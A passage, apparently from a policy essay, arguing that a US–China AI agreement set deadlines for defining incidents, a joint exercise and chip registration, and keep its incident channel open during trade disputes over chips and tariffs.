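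An AI agreement could copy that commitment. The September 2026 texts set a date for the next conversation but no deadline for any result. A written agreement could require both governments to define an incident within three months, hold a joint exercise within six, and start registering new chips within a year. Either government could still miss a deadline, but everyone would be able to see the failure.

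Trade disputes could disrupt even this timetable. The truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it, and China has threatened countermeasures against the November chip rule. If any trade dispute can suspend the AI talks, the incident channel may be unavailable in the kind of crisis it is meant for. The two governments should agree in writing to keep the channel open during disputes over chips and tariffs.
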